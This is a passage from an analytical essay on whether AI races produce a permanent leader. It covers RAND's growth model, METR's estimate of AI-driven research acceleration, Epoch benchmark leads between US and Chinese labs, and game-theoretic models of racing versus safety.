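The range for λx has the largest effect. It runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so about 62.5 percent of the draws are above zero. All of those draws produce a widening gap, because λz is always negative, which makes λx·λz negative, and βρ cannot be lower than zero. The choice of range therefore put those runs in the widening group whatever the values for learning, hardware or investment.

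About 53 to 63 percent of the runs with a negative λx converged. If the range for λx had ended at 0.1 instead of 0.5, three quarters of the draws would have been negative, and roughly 40 to 47 percent of all runs would have converged instead of 20 to 24 percent.

RAND based the upper limit on estimates of how much automation could speed up software research. Better software currently doubles the effective computing power of AI about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. RAND supposed that automation would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress would count towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the extra speed would survive copying by rivals. That gives

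0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which RAND rounded down to 0.5. The half has some support from studies of past progress, but the quarter is an assumption that RAND made for simplicity.

The model also applies the result differently from how it was calculated. The calculation estimates how fast a gap would widen if only the leader had automated its research, but the model multiplies the gap by λx. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. Smaller gaps grow more slowly in the model than the calculation implies, and larger gaps grow faster. With λx at 0.5 and a starting gap of 0.25, the technology equation alone would make the leader's technology more than ten quadrillion times as good after ten years. No coefficient could stay constant through such a change. RAND acknowledges that if diffusion got stronger as the gap grew, the gap would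 become very large but eventually stop growing.

A widening gap can also be small. In the runs where the gap widened but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader ended up only about 30 percent richer on average. (This can't be an ordinary average, because RAND's figures imply that about 1 percent of runs ended with a gap between fiftyfold and a hundredfold, and those alone would pull an ordinary average above twofold.) In such a run, the follower has technically lost the ability to catch up, but twenty years later it could still be a rich country with a strong army.

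### Intervening after the leader pulls ahead

RAND also tested whether a follower could recover late. It restarted the extreme runs from the point when the leader's income reached five times the follower's, then changed the coefficients for the rest of the 20 years. One policy, "full-stack denial", represents tight controls on advanced chips and supply chain restrictions, which slow the leader's research, its learning from deployment and its investment in hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

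| Policy | Strength | Extreme outcomes prevented, with self-improving AI | Extreme outcomes prevented, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

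When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving AI and 6.9 years without it. Strong denial worked better when it started earlier, and if it started soon enough, it prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes that involved self-improving AI.

The poor results against self-improving AI are probably due largely to how RAND defined the policy. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can end self-improvement only where λx was below 0.06, which is true of just 12 percent of the positive draws. A policy that did more damage to the leader's research would show much better results. The high success rate in the other cases is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

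It is unclear who could carry out these policies. In the simulation, the follower cuts the leader off from chips and supply chains. In the actual race, the United States is both the leader and the country that restricts chips. A follower might control nothing the leader needs, in which case the model's conclusion that it should act early would be correct but impossible to follow.

### What the model leaves out

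The model has only two blocs, so no third country can trade with the follower, join an alliance or pass on the leader's technology. It assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. In a version without that assumption, RAND found that a gap could still widen, though probably with different timing. The model also assumes that AI does what its operators want and that nobody misuses it, which excludes most of the dangers that make restraint rational.

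RAND does not claim that a leader with a decisive economic advantage could force others to obey, or that the advantage is permanent. The term describes a state of the competition that could end if the coefficients changed.

The blocs in the model make no decisions, including how much to save, whether to race or when to attack. In the intervention test, the modeller imposes the policy. The model therefore has no bearing on what rational actors would do. At most, it could provide a number for models that do include choices, such as the difference in payoff between building AGI first and building it second. Even that number would depend on how the follower responded. A government that expected to fall further behind every year might spend a wartime share of its income on chips or bomb the leader's data centres, and either response would change the coefficients behind that expectation.

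### How much AI speeds up AI research

Because λx affects the results so much, evidence about how much AI speeds up its own development is especially valuable. The most detailed outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

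METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

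METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. People were still essential to the work. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw signs that it might soon. Reuters' *Anthropic’s models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) adds that METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year.

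Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" and so slow its spread to rivals.

Anthropic's August risk report had earlier given a slightly lower public figure, putting the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version read by METR was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

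The public evidence allows a wide range of estimates of the acceleration, and METR's ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. A new kind of model could have raised the pace without AI doing much of the research. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. But reasoning models explain a further acceleration after October 2025 less well, because developers had been releasing them for about a year by then.

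Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than twice the research, and Cotra (2026) estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She starts by noting that models improve through both more computing power and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

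Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty about the earlier steps. She then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve. Cotra compares the effect to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth far more than hiring ten times as many people.

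For the same reason, large gains on individual tasks don't produce equal gains in overall progress. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Some of that code may be longer than necessary or do things nobody would have bothered with before. Even eight times as much useful code wouldn't make models improve eight times as fast if researchers still had to wait for experiments.

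### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

An intelligence explosion requires the speed-up to keep increasing, so a company that always worked at twice its old speed would not be going through one. Cotra thinks that if the speed-up does keep increasing, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will become good enough at research in 2027 for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers. Kokotajlo, a co-author, had previously given this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

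Diminishing returns counteract this. As discoveries get harder, AI has to contribute more and more labour just to keep progress at about double the old rate. Cotra's estimate of ten times the labour allows for this.

The measurements don't yet settle whether the process is compounding. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. We would expect an increase if the process were compounding, but this one is small compared with the uncertainty. Mowshowitz also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. An informed forecaster was too cautious about how soon AI would start to matter, which is a good reason to take the faster forecasts seriously.

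Even a speed-up that compounds would not necessarily make λx positive, because λx depends on how the leader compares with the follower, and METR compared Anthropic with its own past. If both companies speed up equally, the lead only gets shorter in months, as in Kokotajlo's example of the company with a three-year lead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents speeding up AI research there too, though unevenly.

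If Anthropic's algorithms were improving two to three times as fast and its rivals had gained nothing from AI, RAND's formula would put λx at about 0.17 to 0.35. If the rivals had gained just as much, the formula would give zero, and diffusion would make λx negative. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The drop might also mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than its competitors.

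The answer may differ between the race among American companies and the race between the United States and China. American companies can all run large numbers of AI researchers on similar chips, so automation might speed them all up about equally. Chinese laboratories have far less computing power, which AI researchers need both to run and to carry out experiments. If the shortage keeps these laboratories from automating research on the same scale, λx could be close to zero or negative among American companies and positive between the United States and China.

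## How large the leads are in 2026 and how long they last

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most convenient measure of which company has the best AI model. Epoch AI takes scores from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, and fits them to one scale. As the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a model's expected score on it is

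1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Epoch estimates the abilities that best predict all the scores at once. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the resulting scale.

### First place among the companies

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The previous record, 169, was held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2's score.

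Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. Anthropic's five-point lead lasted about a week, too short a time for OpenAI to have made up four months, so OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly ready when Anthropic released its model. A public lead therefore depends partly on who released a model last.

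First place has changed hands often. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. Half of them led for about seven weeks or less. The longest leads since March 2023 were:

| Model | Company | Reached first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
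| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

These figures understate how long each company led, because a new top model gets its own row even when the same company made the previous one. According to Epoch's release dates and scores, OpenAI led for the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026, except for two periods of about three weeks when Google led.

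OpenAI's margin did not grow, however. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch revises its scores as it adds data, and a later version of its table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the two were level. If leading helped a company pull further ahead, OpenAI should have had more than a tie after leading for most of 21 months. The record so far suggests that leads among American companies shrink over time.

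### How far behind China and open models are

Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A seven-month lag means the best Chinese model is as good as the best American model was seven months earlier.

Until July 2026, most estimates of the lag were falling. In April, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, had overall abilities similar to those of a six-month-old OpenAI model and cyber skills similar to those of a four-month-old Anthropic model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK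 AISI) also found a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on narrow cyber tasks. In 2025, its tests had put open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, six to ten months behind.

The gap in index points changed less steadily. The first three rows of this table use Epoch's scores, and the last uses scaling01's preliminary calculation for Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot.

| 2026 | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Gap in points |
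|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | Kimi K2.5, 148.4 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.7 | 6.3 |
| Late April | Kimi K2.6, 151.4 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | 9.9 |
| Mid-June | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | 8.1 |
| Mid-July | Kimi K3, 155.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | 5.8 |

The last gap may be an underestimate because these scores don't include GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released a week before Kimi K3. The gap widened when OpenAI released a new model in April and narrowed as Chinese companies responded. It was almost the same in July as in January, although comparing only April and July would show China catching up fast.

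Comparing open and closed models is nearly the same as comparing Chinese and American ones, because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up slightly from the three months Epoch found in October 2025. They also put the gap at 8 points, which would be nearly seven months of progress at the average pace, so the lag in months depends a good deal on the method. Either lag makes it harder to keep AI within one alliance, because as long as Chinese companies give away their weights, any country with enough chips can run a model only a few months behind the best.

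### After Kimi K3

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model "reset the AI race overnight". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute called "China has caught up in frontier AI".

Kimi K3's ranking depended on the task. The Decoder reported that it was the first Chinese model to lead a front-end coding ranking based on which web pages people prefer, but that it did badly on the hardest mathematics. *Kimi K3* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, placed it second on a private test of office work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers British and American government tests of its hacking ability.

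| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, preference rating | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Office work, rating | 1,543 | 1,574 |
| Hardest FrontierMath problems solved | about 39% | close to 90% |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws in browser software, out of 41, used to run any code the attacker chose | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already attack small, poorly defended networks by itself. But it was furthest behind in hacking and mathematics, which matter more to a decisive strategic advantage than web design does.

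Estimates of Kimi K3's overall lag ranged from weeks to half a year. scaling01 calculated a lag of about one and a half months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Kimi K3 had cut the lag to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated four months or more, with a median guess of six. He added that models now improve more in a month than they used to. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before.

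All these lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if both improve at the same steady speed, but the forward-looking lag is longer if the leader is improving faster. A leader deciding how long it has to act needs the forward-looking lag. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April 2026, until March 2027. That is a forward-looking lag of 11 months, about twice the backward-looking one. The projected lag was about nine months when based on the trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone.

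The distinction may also explain why one of Amodei's estimates soon seemed wrong. In May he put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later. The government tests suggest that Kimi K3 was at most about five months behind in the backward-looking sense, since it beat GLM-5.2, which had matched an American model from February. But Kimi K3 was still far below the best American models, so Amodei's estimate could still be right as a forecast of when China would reach their level.

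The gap has probably widened since July. The American record had risen by about 13 points by early November. The best Chinese score rose by seven points in the six months before July, and at that pace it would have gained about five more by November. The gap would then be about 14 points instead of six, assuming Epoch did not rescale the index. The lag would have grown much less, from about five months to six and a half, because GPT-5.5 Pro had already passed the projected Chinese score in April. This is an extrapolation, and a single strong Chinese release would make it wrong.

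Two of the companies that might produce such a release are having trouble. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. Z.ai has released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, but new American limits on computing could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. These reports come from unnamed people at or near the companies, but they fit the view that a lead can last while the leader keeps working to block its rivals.

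### Why public rankings can mislead

Commentators often express the gap between the US and China as a percentage, but their figures disagree. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, which ChinaTechNews (2026) called a record low. In October the state newspaper China Daily (2026) put it at around 3 percent and also called that the lowest on record. The figures must come from different scales, and none of them can be converted into time. On Epoch's scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are less than 6 percent apart, although OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

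Gaps between percentage scores also shrink when a test becomes too easy. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. By the formula above, models with abilities of 150, 160 and 170 should score 88, 98 and 99.8 percent. The models are equally spaced in ability, but the gap between scores falls from ten percentage points to less than two. A follower that stays ten ability points behind will seem to catch up, so rankings based on old tests will seem to show that leads shrink over time. Epoch's index reduces the problem by adding harder benchmarks and accounting for their difficulty.

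Companies also choose which results to publish. In DeepSeek's own report, V4 scored roughly level with American models, but CAISI found it behind on several tests that DeepSeek had left out. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the result. Moonshot published 35 test results for Kimi K3, 24 of them for vision or agentic work. None were for hacking, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics tests among them.

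Models that score about the same on a good index can still differ in usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch gave six models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, though their index scores are roughly equal. No model met the full standard on any task. These tasks are a small sample from one organisation, but they suggest that Anthropic may have kept its lead after the rankings showed a tie.

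The largest omission is unreleased models. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported in November 2026 that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Claude Mythos Preview gives an idea of how large a hidden lead can be. Anthropic's employees could use it from 24 February 2026, and scaling01 estimates its index score at 161. The best public model then scored about 156, and OpenAI raised that to about 158 with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. OpenAI released a model as good as Mythos Preview on 23 April, and Anthropic did not sell one to the public until 9 June. For eight weeks, while the rankings put OpenAI first, Anthropic may have led every public model, by about five points at first and about three after 5 March. The true lead could have been shorter, because the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced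 in April, and OpenAI presumably had its own model before releasing it.

Unreleased models make it harder to know whether anyone is winning. If a company stopped releasing its best work, its rivals would seem to catch up even if its lead was growing. Public data could not then refute the view that one company will lead permanently, but the secrecy would not be evidence for that view. A Chinese company could hide a strong model too, though companies that rely on open releases to win customers have less reason to.

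### Chips, data centres and revenue

The American lead is much larger in computing power than in models. By Kahl's figures, American companies control about seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much as their Chinese counterparts, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. If computing power doubled every year in both countries, a sevenfold gap would put China 2.8 years behind, and a hundredfold gap would put it 6.6 years behind.

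China cannot easily close this gap by itself. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told Egypt Independent that Chinese developers can't get enough chips from domestic manufacturers, which American restrictions also hold back. The best Nvidia chips the US government has approved for sale to China are two generations old, and the Chinese government has hesitated to let companies import them because it wants the country to be self-reliant.

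Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage by renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for large amounts of such computing. A longer wait between models would let the gap grow larger before each release, even if each new model were as good as before. A company whose models are five months behind when they appear would be 11 months behind just before its next release if it releases one every six months, and 17 months behind if it releases one a year.

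So far, a lead of several years in computing power has come with a lead of several months in models. This counts against the simplest version of the argument that more chips produce better algorithms and a growing lead, because the lead in models should already have started to grow. Anthropic can answer that China avoided the full effect of having less computing power by renting, smuggling and distilling. The November rule partly tests that answer. If the controls hold and the lag in models stays at about half a year, chips matter less than Anthropic believes.

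The difference in revenue is larger still. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune. Moonshot's was about $300 million in June, according to NDTV, and Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. OpenAI can therefore pay for experiments that neither company could afford. But Alibaba can fund its AI work from its other businesses, and the Chinese government could support any of these Chinese companies.

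Revenue is probably also easier to lose than chips. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of businesses' requests, leaving perhaps 5 percent to OpenAI and Anthropic. A model with a lower price can still cost more to use, though. Axios put Kimi K3's price 40 percent below that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 cost more to run on its office-work test, where the model took nearly an hour per task.

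### What would count as a lead that feeds on itself

People who expect a permanent leader can accept that these leads are short, because they predict that gaps will widen after AI takes over AI research. Humans still do much of that work. Testing the prediction requires measuring how the gaps change as automation advances.

Suppose the leader starts seven points ahead of the follower, and both improve by 14 points a year. After another year, the gaps would be:

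| What happens during the year | Gap in points | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 7 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Both double their speed | 7 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Only the leader doubles its speed | 21 | 9 months | 18 months |

The lag can shrink in months even if the prediction is right. If progress doubles in speed and the lag falls from six months to four, the leader has gained ground, because the lag would have fallen to three if both companies had sped up equally. The prediction would be doubtful if lags kept falling at least as fast as progress sped up, and if first place kept changing after several companies had automated most of their research. It would be more doubtful still if a company that automated late caught up with one that had automated early.

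Evidence for a permanent leader would be one company keeping first place through several generations of models while its rivals' forward-looking lags lengthened. There was a hint of this in July 2026, when scaling01's trend lines had Anthropic gaining 25 points a year and OpenAI 14. At those rates, Anthropic's lead would have kept growing. OpenAI's tie in November suggests that it had sped up too.

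A widening gap between the United States and China would be harder to interpret, because it could come from automated research, the chip rules or the safeguards against distillation, all of which began to have an effect in the same months. Comparing American companies with each other is a better test of the effect of automated research, because export controls don't restrict any of them. The comparison would have to include unreleased models. METR's measurements inside Anthropic are a start, but detecting whether a company is pulling away would require taking the same measurements at its competitors and repeating them as each company automated more of its work.

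## How much the prize for being first drives the speed

AI companies must choose how fast to move before anyone knows whether a lead will last, so their choice depends on how much they expect to gain by being first. A company that expects the winner to stay ahead for good is competing for far more than one that expects its rivals to catch up within a year. Belief in a permanent leader could therefore make a race faster and more dangerous even if the belief is false. Several models vary the size of the prize, which gives some idea of how strong this effect is and what else would keep companies racing.

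### The leader's safety depends on its lead and on enmity

Many later papers build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

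A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity here covers any reason for wanting to win, including profit and national security as well as hatred. A team that expected the winner to lead permanently would have higher enmity, because the losers could never recover what they had lost.

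Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ. The follower can still win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower stays behind if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

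The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. It therefore chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops to 40 percent. The follower could overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but its expected payoff would be 0.3, the same as if it let the leader win (0.5 × 0.6). At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

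In this model, the follower's enmity, not the leader's, limits the leader's precautions. A leader could be more careful if its rival had less to fear from losing. The most dangerous race is a tie, because any precaution would then lose a team first place. The leading American companies were close to a tie in public rankings for much of 2026. A comfortable lead is safer partly because the follower can't attack in this model, whereas Katzke and Futerman expected such a lead to provoke an attack.

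Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
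| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, because the two best teams in a crowded field tend to be closer together. Information about rivals usually raises the risk too, because a team that knows the race is close knows that cutting corners could decide who wins.

Both patterns have exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know about each other than if they know only about themselves. With two teams, a maximum capability of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if everything is public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability. More teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, going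 from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take risks under those conditions and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

The result about information is a poor argument against inspections, because teams in the model choose their safety levels only once. They cannot make an agreement, catch a rival breaking it and respond.

### Deploying at an expected loss

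In *Racing to the Precipice*, the worst possible payoff is zero, so no team can expect to lose by taking part. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses a model in which deploying AGI can be worse than never building it, and finds that rational players may deploy it anyway.

Two players are each able to deploy AGI. Let V be its value, π the chance that it is safe, D each player's loss in a catastrophe, I the cost of deploying, and S the share of V that goes to the follower. The expected payoffs are:

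- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both players suffer the catastrophe, so the term containing D cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

(1 − 2S)πV > I.

Suppose V is 100, π is 60 percent, D is 200, I is 10 and S is 0. The leader expects 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, and the follower expects −80. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lose 30 than 80. If D were 2,000, the leader would expect −750 and the follower −800, so deploying first would still be better by 50. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It widens as D grows, because a larger D makes deployment less worthwhile without making either player more willing to wait.

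Tan assumes total victory by setting S, the follower's share of the prize, close to zero, on the grounds that AGI would let its owner dominate in every domain. If S were one half, the follower would get as much of the prize as the leader without the downsides of deploying, and nobody would hurry.

But a large advantage short of total victory is enough to produce this result. In the example, leading is better than following until the follower's share reaches about 42 percent. If the follower gets 30 percent, the leader expects −48 and the follower −62, so both still rush to deploy at a loss.

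The result depends more on what the rival does. Tan compares only leading and following, so if a player waits, its rival always deploys an AGI that is no safer. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that doesn't launch its missiles may avoid war.

Suppose instead that if one player waits, its rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody does. Waiting is then worth −80q in the original example, which is better than −30 if q is below 37.5 percent. If D is 2,000, waiting is better if q is below about 94 percent. The size of the catastrophe now matters a great deal, as it did in the threshold between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Tan presents his model as a description of a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. That may be accurate, but it means that the fatalism the model seems to explain is one of its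 assumptions.

Tan makes the same assumption in predicting that a "warning shot", an AI disaster that people survive, would not slow the race. A warning shot would change nothing if each player remained certain that the other would deploy. But if it persuaded each player that the other had become more cautious, q would fall and both might wait.

A player that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. If the player's AGI had a 60 percent chance of being safe and the rival's had 50 percent, the premium would be 200 × 0.1 = 20, or 200 if D were 2,000. The players most afraid of a catastrophe would have the strongest reason to race, if each thought itself more careful than its rival. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk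 and Altman, though they can't all be right about being the most careful.

### More companies and more resources

Tan's players take the danger as given, but in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), it depends on how companies divide their resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

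There is also a critical market size. Each company expects to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer companies than this. If there are more, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the company that does it, but they all keep racing. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Tan's reasoning is the same, but here the number of competitors determines whether the expected value is positive, so a regulator could in principle make it positive again by reducing that number.

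Giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes AGI more dangerous only when the number of companies exceeds a critical size. Below that size, extra resources can make AGI safer because companies spend some of them on safety. A tax on chips could therefore backfire if only two or three companies were racing. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

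Nobody knows whether the five leading American developers are above or below the critical size, since that depends on quantities such as how much safety a given amount of money buys. Mergers would also have a drawback separate from the risk of catastrophe, because they would leave fewer companies able to challenge the winner if a lead turned out to be permanent.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a government laboratory that puts safety first. It could offer a safer route to AGI and, according to UChicago Harris, encourage private companies to be more careful.

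### Three labs and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a race's speed comes from the prize. It models three labs going through a takeoff that begins with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A slower lab has more time to learn about safety before reaching each new level of capability, but it also spends more months running dangerous systems.

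A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chances of winning it. The size of that advantage depends on the contest sensitivity, κ. Gan puts κ at 0.075 per month, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals still wins only 55 percent of the time, so arriving first is far from a guarantee of winning the prize.

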